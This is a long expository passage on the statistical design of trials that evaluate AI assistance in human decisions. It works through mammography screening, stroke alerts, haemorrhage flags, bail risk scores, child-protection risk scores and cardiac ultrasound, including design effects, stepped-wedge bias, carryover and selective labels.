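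### Three kinds of clinic day

The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arms with equal odds of assignment. On control days, two people read each mammogram as usual. In one AI arm, a person reads the images first and the AI then checks for cancers the person may have missed. In the other AI arm, the AI rates the images before anyone reads them. One person reads those with a low rating, two people read those with a high rating, and both can see the AI's results. People settle any disagreement by arbitration, and in this arm they also arbitrate every case the AI rates as very likely to be cancer. At least one person reads every image, so EDITH has no automated-only arm.

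Each centre runs all three arms, so differences between centres largely cancel out when researchers compare the arms. The trial also randomly assigns one AI product to each centre. *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, gives the number of AI companies as four. Each product would therefore run at only seven or eight centres, too few for a good comparison between products. For a better comparison, the researchers plan to run the products on stored mammograms from the trial. If they include images from control days, they will also have AI scores for the control arm, which MASAI lacks.

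The main outcomes are the share of women with a cancer found at screening and the share recalled. An AI arm passes on recall if it leads to no more than 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women. For detection, the registry entry defines 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women as clinically meaningful and the null hypothesis as any smaller difference. With 220,000 women in each arm and detection rates like MASAI's, the margin of error would be about 0.45 per 1,000. Taken literally, the null hypothesis therefore requires an AI arm to find about 1.45 more cancers per 1,000 than the control arm, slightly more than MASAI's final difference of 1.4. If the researchers only want to show that the difference is above zero, about 0.45 more per 1,000 would be enough.

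Interval cancers will be reported later, after the women have had another screening round or more than three years of follow-up. The first results will therefore provide little evidence on whether cancers were missed because there was no second reader.

Women will not know which arm they are in, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). Concealing the arm matters more when clinic days are randomized than when individual women are, because a woman who knew that Tuesday was an AI day could ask for Wednesday.

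### Why 500 cases can count as 83

Randomizing individual cases gives the most precision, but the same reviewers usually work in both arms and can carry habits from one to the other, as MASAI's sixteen radiologists may have done. Randomizing reviewers limits each one to a single process, but colleagues in different arms can still talk. Randomizing whole sites mostly prevents that too.

The cost comes from the resemblance between cases that share a site or a reviewer. Suppose each outcome has variance σ², and the correlation between two outcomes from the same site is ρ. The average of *m* cases from one site then has variance

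[*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²] / *m*² = (σ² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which multiplies the required sample size. With 500 cases per site and a correlation of 0.01, it is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or 5.99. A trial that would need 10,000 cases if it randomized them individually needs about 60,000 if it randomizes sites, because the 500 cases from each site carry only as much information as about 83 unrelated ones.

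Collecting more cases at the same sites helps very little. With 5,000 cases per site, the design effect rises to 51, and each site provides as much information as 98 unrelated cases. Adding cases can't raise the equivalent number above 1/ρ, which is 100 here, so the trial has to recruit more sites.

The table applies the formula to a trial with EDITH's planned 660,000 women and 30 centres. The other figures are invented: 50 women per clinic day, 150 readers who are each assigned a separate group of women, and a correlation of 0.001 for every unit.

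| Unit of randomization | Women per unit | Number of units | Design effect | Equivalent number of unrelated women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 660,000 | 1 | 660,000 |
| Clinic day | 50 | 13,200 | 1.05 | 629,000 |
| Reader | 4,400 | 150 | 5.4 | 122,000 |
| Centre | 22,000 | 30 | 23 | 29,000 |

So EDITH loses very little precision by randomizing clinic days, whereas it could have lost most of it by assigning each centre to a single arm. But randomizing clinic days does little to stop readers from carrying habits from one arm to another. A centre's readers will work in all three arms unless the centre divides them between the arms, and they may well read images from a control day and an AI day in the same week.

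Trials with very few sites have a further problem. There are only six ways to assign four sites to two arms of two. Even if the new process had no effect, the two sites that were going to do best would both be assigned to it one time in six, no matter how many cases each site handled.

### Four offices and five periods

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts with the old process and ends with the new one, and researchers randomize the order in which sites switch. For example, four benefits offices might start with automated-only processing and add human review one at a time. Each site serves as its own comparison, so stable differences between sites don't distort the comparison between processes.

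| Office | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No review | Review | Review | Review | Review |
| B | No review | No review | Review | Review | Review |
| C | No review | No review | No review | Review | Review |
| D | No review | No review | No review | No review | Review |

The standard model for the outcome of claim *k* at office *i* in period *j* is

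Y<sub>ijk</sub> = μ + α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + θX<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ijk</sub>

Here μ is the overall level, α<sub>i</sub> is the effect of office i, β<sub>j</sub> is the effect of period j, and ε<sub>ijk</sub> is the remaining variation. X<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the office has review in that period and 0 if it doesn't, so θ is the effect of review. If errors at office A fall from 20 to 14 per 1,000 claims between periods 1 and 2, while errors at the other three offices fall from 20 to 18, that step suggests review prevents 4 errors per 1,000 claims.

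The period effects are essential because each office starts without review and adds it later. In this schedule, the average office-period with review falls in period 4 and the average one without it in period 2. If review does nothing but errors fall by 2 per 1,000 each period for some other reason, a plain comparison will show 4 fewer errors per 1,000 with review. Adjusting for offices but not for periods raises the false benefit to 5. The full model gives the correct answer of zero, provided the trend is the same in every office.

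A software update can make the estimate misleading even in the full model. Suppose review prevents 20 errors per 1,000 claims until the start of period 4, when an update makes the algorithm more accurate at every office. Review then prevents only 10, because there are fewer errors to catch. The period effects absorb the general fall in errors, but the model uses a single effect of review, θ, for all periods. With equal numbers of claims in each cell and a separate constant for each office, the estimate is 17. That is much closer to the old effect, even though seven of the ten office-periods with review come after the update. Period 5 contributes nothing to the average because every office has review by then. An agency that introduced review because of this result would prevent only 10 errors per 1,000 claims instead of the estimated 17.

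The model's estimate can be even less accurate if the effect grows with exposure. Clerks might prevent 4 errors per 1,000 in their first period of reviewing, then 8, 12 and 16 as they learn where the algorithm tends to fail. The average over all office-periods with review is 8, but the model's estimate is 2, which is lower than the effect in any period.

For example, in period 5, office D starts reviewing and prevents 4 errors per 1,000. The clerks at A, B and C are also improving, so each of those offices prevents 4 more errors per 1,000 than in the previous period. All four offices improve by the same amount, so the model treats the whole improvement as a calendar effect. Researchers can avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure, but each estimate then uses less data and has a wider margin of error.

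### Stroke alerts in four Houston hospitals

Some strokes happen because a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot in a procedure called thrombectomy, which works better the sooner it starts. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a stepped-wedge trial of software that looks for these blockages on brain scans and alerts the care team on their phones.

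Four hospitals in the Houston area took part between January 2021 and February 2022. The plan was to go four months without the software's alerts, then switch them on at one hospital after another, six weeks apart. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because its many trainees needed more time to prepare. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues thought it impractical to randomize patients, since staff in an emergency might not know whether to expect an alert. The hospitals were also reluctant to withhold the software for long.

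Doctors read the scans and decided on treatment both before and after the switch, so the trial compared doctors who had an algorithm's help with doctors who didn't, and did not randomize human review. Besides the algorithm, the help included a phone application that let the whole team see the images and message one another.

The analysis covered 243 patients who had the procedure, 140 before the switch (including nine treated during a two-week transition) and 103 after it. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes before and 88 minutes after. In the main model, which adjusted for age, sex and stroke severity, the estimated reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% interval 4.2 to 18.2).

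That model included an effect for each hospital but none for time, so it was open to the trend problem described above. Stroke centres constantly try to shorten this interval, partly because their accreditation depends on it. When Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues added the number of months since the trial began, the estimate hardly moved, at 11.3 minutes, but the confidence interval widened to between 0.5 and 22.1. That widening is equivalent to losing more than half the patients, and it happened because the alerts were mostly in use in the later months. This second analysis is the better guide. It still favours the alerts, but its confidence interval only just excludes zero, and it assumes that any trend follows a straight line.

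Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues also looked for a trend in times among patients treated before the switch. Times fell by only 0.007 minutes a day (P = 0.80). This is weak reassurance, because the estimate was so imprecise that a fall of 0.06 minutes a day was also compatible with the data. Over six months, that would be 11 minutes, as much as the whole effect.

The academic hospital was fixed in last place, so only the order of the other three was randomized, with six possible orders. A test based only on that randomization could not give a P value below one in six, however large the effect. The published P value below 0.01 therefore depends on the model's assumptions about how patients and hospitals vary, and random assignment supports it less than readers might assume from the word "randomized."

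Deaths fell from 31% of patients to 13%, a drop that is hard to attribute to saving 11 minutes. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation, though they noted lower rates of internal carotid artery blockage and symptomatic brain haemorrhage after the switch, neither of them statistically significant. They did not adjust the comparison of deaths for calendar time or anything else. The size of the drop suggests that the two groups of patients, or their care, may have differed in ways unrelated to the alerts.

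The trial also included only patients who had the procedure. If an alert led doctors to treat someone whose blockage they would otherwise have missed, that patient was included, but a similar patient scanned before the alerts began was left out. The trial therefore did not measure how many blockages doctors missed. The software received scans from the start of the study, before it sent any alerts, so researchers may be able to compare its results from that period with what the doctors did.

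Some physicians rotated between the hospitals and could have brought faster routines to hospitals that did not yet have alerts, which would make the measured effect too small. There is less evidence that the effect grew with exposure, since staff began using the application as soon as each hospital switched and treatment times showed no clear trend afterwards.

Despite these weaknesses, staggering the switches gave more information than a single before-and-after comparison. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 patients treated at one hospital before it introduced the same company's software in July 2020 with 138 treated afterwards. Because the study had only one hospital and one switch, its design cannot separate the software's effects from those of everything else that changed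 that summer, including the response to the pandemic.

### Switching flags on and off

A stepped-wedge trial switches each site only once, so the treatment's effect is hard to separate from changes over time. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly switching a process on or off for each day or shift at the same site, so that a slow trend affects both conditions about equally. EDITH's clinic days work roughly like this.

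*A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (Wismüller and Stockmaster, 2020) describes a trial at the University of Rochester's hospital of software that flags suspected brain haemorrhages on the list of scans waiting for a radiologist. The software analysed 620 head scans over 14 days and found signs of haemorrhage in 122. For each of those scans, the system suppressed the flag with a probability of 50%. Because the trial switched flagging by case rather than by shift, flagged and unflagged scans with suspected haemorrhages could be on the list at the same time.

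Radiologists reported the 66 flagged scans after an average of 73 minutes and the 56 unflagged scans after an average of 132 minutes. The 59-minute difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. But reporting times varied widely, and the published standard deviations imply a two-sided 95% confidence interval from about 3 minutes slower to 121 minutes faster for flagged scans.

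Switching flags on or off case by case also creates interference between cases. When a radiologist opens a flagged scan first, the others wait, including any haemorrhage whose flag the system suppressed. The unflagged scans then wait longer than they would in a hospital with no flags, so the trial overstates the benefit of flagging. The distortion was probably small here, because fewer than five of about 44 head scans a day were flagged.

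A missing flag can mislead in another way, because in this trial it could mean that the software had found nothing, that it hadn't analysed the scan, or that the system had suppressed a positive result. If radiologists took it as a sign that the scan was normal, they would read unflagged haemorrhages less urgently than they would without any software. Wismüller and Stockmaster describe an alternative in which positive and negative results have different marks on the list, so an unmarked scan means only that no result is available. Switching whole shifts would avoid both problems, as long as radiologists knew whether the flags were on.

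A longer study with the same coin toss, *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)* (Wismüller, Stockmaster and Vosoughi, 2022), looked at missed haemorrhages. It covered 1,936 scans over 47 days, and the software rated 381 of them as positive. A specialist checked the cases where the software seemed to have found a haemorrhage and the radiologist's report had not. Radiologists had missed one haemorrhage among the 190 positive scans that were flagged and five among the 191 that were not. If flags made no difference, six misses would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. The study could not count haemorrhages that both the software and the radiologist missed, because the specialist did not check scans that the software had rated as negative.

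A trial that turned flags on for some shifts and off for others would need to balance the time of day. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson (2025) measured how long radiologists took to report blood clots in the lungs before and after a hospital introduced software that moved suspected cases up the list.

| | Before the software | With the software | Time saved |
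|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes |
| Off-hours | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes |

The software presumably helps more in work hours because flagging a case only saves time if other cases are waiting ahead of it. Suppose that, by chance, a short trial had the software on only during off-hours and off only during work hours. With Thompson's averages, the software would appear to save 26.9 minutes. With the opposite assignment, it would appear to add 1.9 minutes. To prevent this, researchers can randomize separately within each type of shift, for instance by turning the software on for a random half of weekday mornings.

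### Backlogs, habits and the length of a period

When a process switches on and off, its effects can carry over from one period to the next. If radiologists without flags leave twenty scans unread at the end of a shift, the next shift inherits them and its reporting times get longer, even if its own flags are on. Yu, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects*, warn that many analyses assume there is no carry-over, which can bias the results. They instead assume that carry-over lasts for a limited number of periods, *m*, so an outcome depends on the current period and the *m* before it.

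Suppose a backlog takes two shifts to clear, so *m* is 2. To learn how a hospital would perform with flags always on or always off, researchers need shifts that follow two others with the same setting. If they toss a coin for every shift, only a quarter of shifts qualify. If they toss it once every three shifts and keep the result for all three, two-thirds do. With three shifts a day, each toss then covers a full day, so both settings are also tested at the same times of day.

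Longer periods mean fewer tosses, though. Two weeks contain 42 shifts but only 14 days, and a busy day affects all three of its shifts. Tossing once a week would give only two tosses, and half the time both weeks would get the same process, leaving nothing to compare. Yu and colleagues calculate when to randomize to minimize the worst-case error. Researchers have to supply a value for *m*, and because they may guess wrong, Yu and colleagues also provide a method for estimating it from the data.

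A simpler precaution is to exclude the start of each period from the analysis. If a backlog takes two hours to clear, this discards a quarter of an eight-hour shift but only a twelfth of a 24-hour period.

None of this works for habits that last for months, such as those that radiologists may pick up from the AI's marks. If the AI helps a radiologist find 10 more cancers per 10,000 women, and she would still find 4 of those on days without it, alternating days will show a benefit of only 6. A stepped-wedge trial suits lasting changes better because no site returns to the old process.

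EDITH is exposed to this problem from the start. According to the University of Warwick, for a short time after each centre joins, two people read the mammograms as usual but can also consider the AI's result, partly to get used to it. Many readers will therefore have worked with the AI before their first control day. Each centre's records from before it joined could show whether double reading has changed, although new staff or equipment could also cause a change.

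## Showing or hiding the algorithm's advice in court and child protection

In American criminal courts, a judge decides whether an arrested person goes free before trial. Algorithms can estimate the risk of releasing someone, but courts don't let them make the decision, so researchers can't randomly assign some people to an algorithm and others to a judge. They can instead randomly choose in which cases the judge sees the algorithm's estimate. A judge decides in both arms, so the trial measures the effect of showing the advice. Researchers can also use the data to calculate limits on how well the algorithm would have done alone.

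### Even-numbered cases in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, took part in a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA gives an arrested person a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of committing a new crime before the case ends, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula combines the scores with other facts, such as the type of charge, and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail. A person given a signature bond pays nothing and signs a promise to return to court, while cash bail requires a deposit before release.

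Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe a trial with only one judge. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the clerk's office calculated the PSA for all of them. In even-numbered cases, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. The judge received no printout in the other cases. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and time in the area.

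Assignment by odd and even numbers doesn't meet the CONSORT guidance's strict standard for randomization, but in Dane County it was probably close enough to random. Only the employee who assigned the numbers knew them, so prosecutors couldn't time a charge to get or avoid a score. The two groups also had similar backgrounds.

### How often the judge agreed

The clerk's office scored every case, so researchers can compare the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations in both arms. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the counts for 1,891 people, using only each person's first case in the study.

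| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| All disagreements | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |

Showing the judge the score reduced disagreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points (95% interval about 1.7 to 9.5). Assuming the score never led the judge to reject a recommendation they would otherwise have followed, it led them to adopt the recommendation in about a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The judge imposed cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it didn't, so the overall share of people given cash bail barely changed (25.2% without the score and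 25.6% with it).

More agreement with the algorithm does not necessarily improve judges' decisions, because following bad advice makes them worse. To tell whether the decisions improved, researchers need to know what the arrested people did afterward.

### What a bail decision hides

Court records show whether a person released on a signature bond committed a new crime. If the judge imposes cash bail instead, researchers can't observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Because of this selective labels problem, they can count the people whom the judge wrongly released but not the people who didn't need cash bail.

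Looking only at the people released doesn't solve the problem. Of the 705 people given a signature bond in each arm, 211 committed a new crime when the score was hidden and 202 when it was shown. The judge may have chosen better, but a judge can lower this number just by releasing fewer people. Researchers also can't assume that people given cash bail would have behaved like those released, because the judge presumably imposed bail on people who seemed more dangerous. Some of the judge's reasons would have been in the police account, which isn't in the data.

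Cash bail also differs from detention because some people pay and go free. In the arm without scores, 53 of the 238 people given cash bail committed a new crime. Even for people who paid and went free, the records don't show what they would have done on a signature bond.

### A known difference between two unknown error rates

Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that the difference between the arms' error rates can be calculated from a trial like this one, even though neither rate can be. They count cash bail as an error if the person would not have offended on a signature bond, and a signature bond as an error if the person offends.

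Let *W* be the share of all cases in which the judge wrongly released someone. Let *R* be the share in which the judge rightly imposed cash bail, and *U* the share in which the judge imposed it unnecessarily. Researchers observe *W* directly. They don't observe *R* and *U* separately, but they observe their sum, *B*, the share of cases in which the judge imposed cash bail.

Everyone who would offend if released falls into either *W* or *R*. Random assignment makes the share of such people the same in both arms, apart from chance. If Δ stands for the change when the judge sees the score, then

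Δ*W* + Δ*R* = 0

Any fall in wrongful releases therefore means an equal rise in rightly imposed bail. Since *B* = *R* + *U*, the change in unnecessary bail is

Δ*U* = Δ*B* − Δ*R* = Δ*B* + Δ*W*

and the change in the error rate is

Δ*W* + Δ*U* = 2Δ*W* + Δ*B*

Both terms on the right are observable. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 cases in each arm, where *x* is the unknown number of people in the first arm who received cash bail and would have offended without it.

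| | Score hidden | Score shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given cash bail | 300 | 320 | +20 |
| Wrongly released | 140 | 110 | −30 |
| Rightly given cash bail | *x* | *x* + 30 | +30 |
| Unnecessarily given cash bail | 300 − *x* | 290 − *x* | −10 |
| All errors | 440 − *x* | 400 − *x* | −40 |

*x* could be anything from 0 to 290, so without the score the judge could have been wrong in 15% to 44% of cases. Showing the score prevented 40 errors whatever the value of *x*.

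The same calculation can be done with the counts Imai and colleagues published for Dane County. All figures are percentage-point changes when the judge saw the score.

| Behaviour predicted | Wrongly released | Unnecessary cash bail | All errors | 95% interval for all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −6.6 to +8.1 |
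| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 | −3.0 to +7.0 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for people's backgrounds, also found no significant improvement from showing the score. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the intervals in the table are wide enough that showing the score could have prevented or caused an error in one case out of twenty.

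### Limits on how the algorithm would have done alone

As in the paired screening studies, a comparison between the judge and the PSA depends only on the cases where they disagreed. The arm without scores had 284 such cases.

In 195 of those disagreements, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, so the outcome is known. Suppose that 60 of the 195 offended (this number is invented, but the others are real). The PSA's recommendation would have been right for those 60 and would have led to unnecessary bail for the other 135. In the remaining 89 disagreements, the PSA recommended release and the judge imposed cash bail. Nobody knows how many of those people would have offended on a signature bond, but the number must be between 0 and 89.

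| PSA alone, compared with the judge | If none of the 89 would have offended | If all 89 would have offended |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary cash bail | 46 more | 135 more |
| Wrongly released | 60 fewer | 29 more |
| All errors | 14 fewer | 164 more |

In this example, the PSA would certainly have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge, but it might have made slightly fewer errors overall.

The arm with scores helps narrow these limits. Among people the PSA recommended releasing, the judge imposed cash bail in 11% of cases when shown the score and 15% when it was hidden, so more of this group's outcomes are known in the arm with scores. Since random assignment makes the group alike in both arms, those outcomes restrict how many of the 89 could have been safe or dangerous to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues derived the tightest limits the data allow. The limits are closer together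 when the judge and the algorithm agree more often.

### More unnecessary bail from the algorithm

With these limits, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, whichever of the three behaviours defined an error. They found no clear difference in wrongful releases.

Whether the PSA would have been worse overall depends on how bad an unnecessary bail is compared with a wrongful release. If a wrongful release counts as a harm of 1 and an unnecessary bail as a harm of *ℓ*, the expected harm for a person whose chance of offending is *p* is *p* if they are released and *ℓ*(1 − *p*) if bail is imposed. Bail is the better choice only if *p* is above *ℓ*/(1 + *ℓ*).

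For violent crime, the judge did significantly better than the PSA when *ℓ* was at least 0.35. At that value, bail is imposed only on people with at least a 26% chance of a violent offence. For missed court dates, *ℓ* had to be at least 1.63, which corresponds to a 62% chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also report in their introduction that the PSA had a significantly higher error rate on missed court dates. That is hard to reconcile with the threshold of 1.63, because an error rate gives both mistakes the same weight, which means *ℓ* is 1.

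The result for violent crime reflects the PSA's severity more than its ability to rank people by risk. Only about 5% of the people in the study committed a violent crime, but the PSA recommended cash bail for over a third of everyone in the study, partly because of the other two risks. With equal weights, almost any rule that imposes so much bail will do badly. Releasing everyone would also have done better than the judge, unless more than half of the people given cash bail would have committed a violent crime on a signature bond.

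Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge and made more errors overall. Current models are much more capable, but any model given only these inputs would lack the police account and the lawyers' information.

An average can also hide opposite changes in different groups. In the published counts, when the judge saw the score, cash bail fell from 21% to 16% among women and rose from 26% to 28% among men. Chance could explain either change, and Imai and colleagues call their evidence of a difference between the sexes suggestive.

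All these results come from interim data. According to the documentation for *aihuman*, the software package that includes the data, they cover half the study's observations and half the follow-up period, and should serve only to illustrate methods. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the same warning in their analysis, but state the findings without it in the abstract of their 2025 journal version.

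The definition of an error considers only what people would do if released. If someone would commit a crime with or without cash bail, imposing bail counts as a correct decision even though it prevented nothing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose scores that consider what people would do both with and without cash bail. Applying these scores to the Dane County trial led them to substantively different conclusions about which policies were best.

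### A judge who sees half the scores

A court that adopted the PSA would show it in every case. Raji and Liu object that the trial may not predict the effect of doing so, because a judge who sees scores in half of all cases may treat them differently from a judge who always sees them. The judge might ignore scores that appear too rarely. A judge who wants to be consistent might also learn what the PSA tends to recommend and apply that to the cases without a score.

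In Raji and Liu's models, the probability that a judge follows the recommendation in a case they would otherwise have decided differently changes with experience. In the exposure model, this probability rises with the share of past cases that had scores. It falls with high-risk predictions in the capacity model and with mistaken predictions in the trust model.

The direction of the bias depends on the model. In Dane County, the judge appears to have followed the recommendation in about 20% of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it. The table shows two hypothetical judges who would both have behaved that way during the trial. It assumes that, as in the arm without scores, the PSA recommends cash bail for 36% of people, about 11 percentage points more than the share for whom the judge would impose it alone.

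| | Exposure model | Capacity model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of following the PSA | 0.10 + 0.20 × share of cases with scores | 0.30 − 0.55 × share of cases with high-risk scores |
| Scores in half the cases | 20% | 20% |
| Resulting rise in cash bail | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Scores in every case | 30% | 10% |
| Resulting rise in cash bail | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |

The trial would understate the effect of full adoption for the first judge and overstate it for the second, and no one could tell from its data which kind of judge it had studied. The observed rise of 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, is compatible with both. The trust model fits this court less well because, as Raji and Liu point out, it requires the judge to learn how predictions turned out before deciding later cases, and cash bail hides some of those outcomes.

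Imai and colleagues tested whether the scores in some cases affected decisions in others, and found no significant sign of it. But their test keeps the share of cases with scores constant and only reshuffles which cases had them. It could detect a judge who reacts to the score in the previous case, but it has almost no power to detect the habits in the exposure model, because after the first few dozen cases the judge has seen scores about half the time in any order. Restricting the analysis to each defendant's first case doesn't help either, because it removes influence between cases that share a defendant but not between cases that share a judge.

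Raji and Liu recommend randomizing judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see scores and others never do. They also simulated several judges with the Dane County data. Changing how often each judge saw scores altered the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Only 154 of the 1,891 people were non-white women, and the simulation assumed that judges behave as modeled. It shows that the choice of design could matter a lot, but not that the real judge behaved this way. With a single judge, finding out would have required varying the share of cases with scores over time, for example by showing scores in every case for some months and in none for others.

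### Risk scores for child protection teams

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports an experiment in Colorado that tested an algorithm's advice on hundreds of cases, with about 170 social workers taking part instead of one judge. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate each family. They investigated around 30% of families and usually had no further contact with the rest.

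The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection, which the workers could also look up, and didn't use the new allegation. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden. Families reported again stayed in the same arm, so the trial compares lasting access to the scores with no access. The workers didn't have to consult the scores, but they recorded them in their notes for at least 73% of the discussions where scores were available.

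Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with hospital records for 4,681 children, so they could observe the outcome whether or not a team had investigated. This avoids the problem that cash bail causes in Dane County. They still couldn't tell which decisions were right, because nobody knows what would have happened to an investigated child without the investigation.

| | Scores hidden | Change with scores | P value |
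|---|---|---|---|
| Index of harm (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

The index combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, substance exposure and avoidable emergency visits. All six fell, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figure of 21% suggests. The 95% interval for injuries runs from about 43% fewer to 2% more. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not the way of combining them, and they had not planned the comparison of the worst 1%. A simple count of visits in the six categories fell by 13% (P = 0.10). The trial detected no change in how many children entered foster care or how often people reported them again, although it was too small to detect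 even a large change in foster care.

A technical fault provided some further support. For 11% of the children whose scores should have been visible, workers tried to look up the score and couldn't. Those children fared about the same as those whose scores were hidden.

### Better choices without following the score

The teams with scores did not investigate more families or shift their investigations toward children with high scores. The chance of an investigation was almost unrelated to the score in both arms. If Grimon and Mills had measured only agreement with the algorithm, as in the table for Dane County, they would have concluded that the scores made no difference.

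But the teams appear to have chosen different children to investigate when they saw scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the teams had seen scores, compared with 6% when they hadn't. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with scores, although the 95% interval just includes zero. These children weren't investigated in either arm, so a difference in harm would mean that teams with scores were better at recognizing who was safe.

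The notes from team meetings suggest how this happened. With scores, workers were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about urgency, family history or recent change. The benefit was concentrated in complicated reports, such as those where workers had noted that something was unclear. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, leaving them more attention for what was new in the allegation. A high score also doesn't mean a visit will help. Thirty percent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the past year.

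Showing the scores may also have reduced racial differences in investigation rates. When the scores were hidden, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. When the scores were visible, the two rates were comparable. The sample had only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

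### Why no child went to the algorithm alone

Letting the algorithm decide would have been illegal in some cases. Colorado's teams must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and should not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the allegation.

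Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the arm without scores and assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children outside this 30% whom the teams had investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. For children in the 30% whom the teams had not investigated, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps.

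Teams with scores did better than this favourable version of the algorithm for any benefit of investigation below one standard deviation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract makes the stronger claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. This may well be true, because real automation would probably do worse than the favourable version. How much worse depends on the harm to children who would no longer be investigated, which the trial did not measure. There is firmer evidence that the algorithm alone would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the teams did without scores.

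The same workers handled both arms, so Raji and Liu's objection applies here too. Investigating one family may also have left less time for another whose scores were hidden. Grimon and Mills checked whether decisions or outcomes changed on days when a larger share of the other families had visible scores. They found no significant effect on investigations, discussion time or harm, but the confidence intervals were wide, and a comparison between days can't detect habits that build up over months.

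During the trial, the teams saw scores for about half of families. When it ended, the county made the scores available for every child. Researchers could use hospital records from the following years to check whether the benefit grew or faded, but they would no longer have a randomized group without scores for comparison.

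## How knowing about the trial changes reviewers

The social workers in Colorado could see whether a family had a score, and MASAI's radiologists knew which reading list they had opened. Reviewers who know which arm a case is in may treat the arms differently for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm's quality. They may try harder because researchers are watching, or distrust a result because a machine produced it. A heart-ultrasound trial in Los Angeles addressed the distrust by not telling reviewers whether a machine or a person had made the first assessment.

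### Cardiologists who didn't know who went first

The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors use it to decide, for example, who might need an implanted defibrillator. A sonographer usually traces the chamber's outline on an ultrasound scan, and a cardiologist then checks the tracing and can redraw it. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,495 scans to initial tracing by an AI system or a sonographer. Ten cardiologists reviewed the results.

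The cardiologists changed the initial ejection fraction estimate by more than 5 points in 16.8% of scans assessed by AI and 27.2% of those assessed by sonographers, a difference of 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 13.2). A person reviewed every scan, so the trial compares AI and sonographers as sources of the initial estimate and has no automated-only arm.

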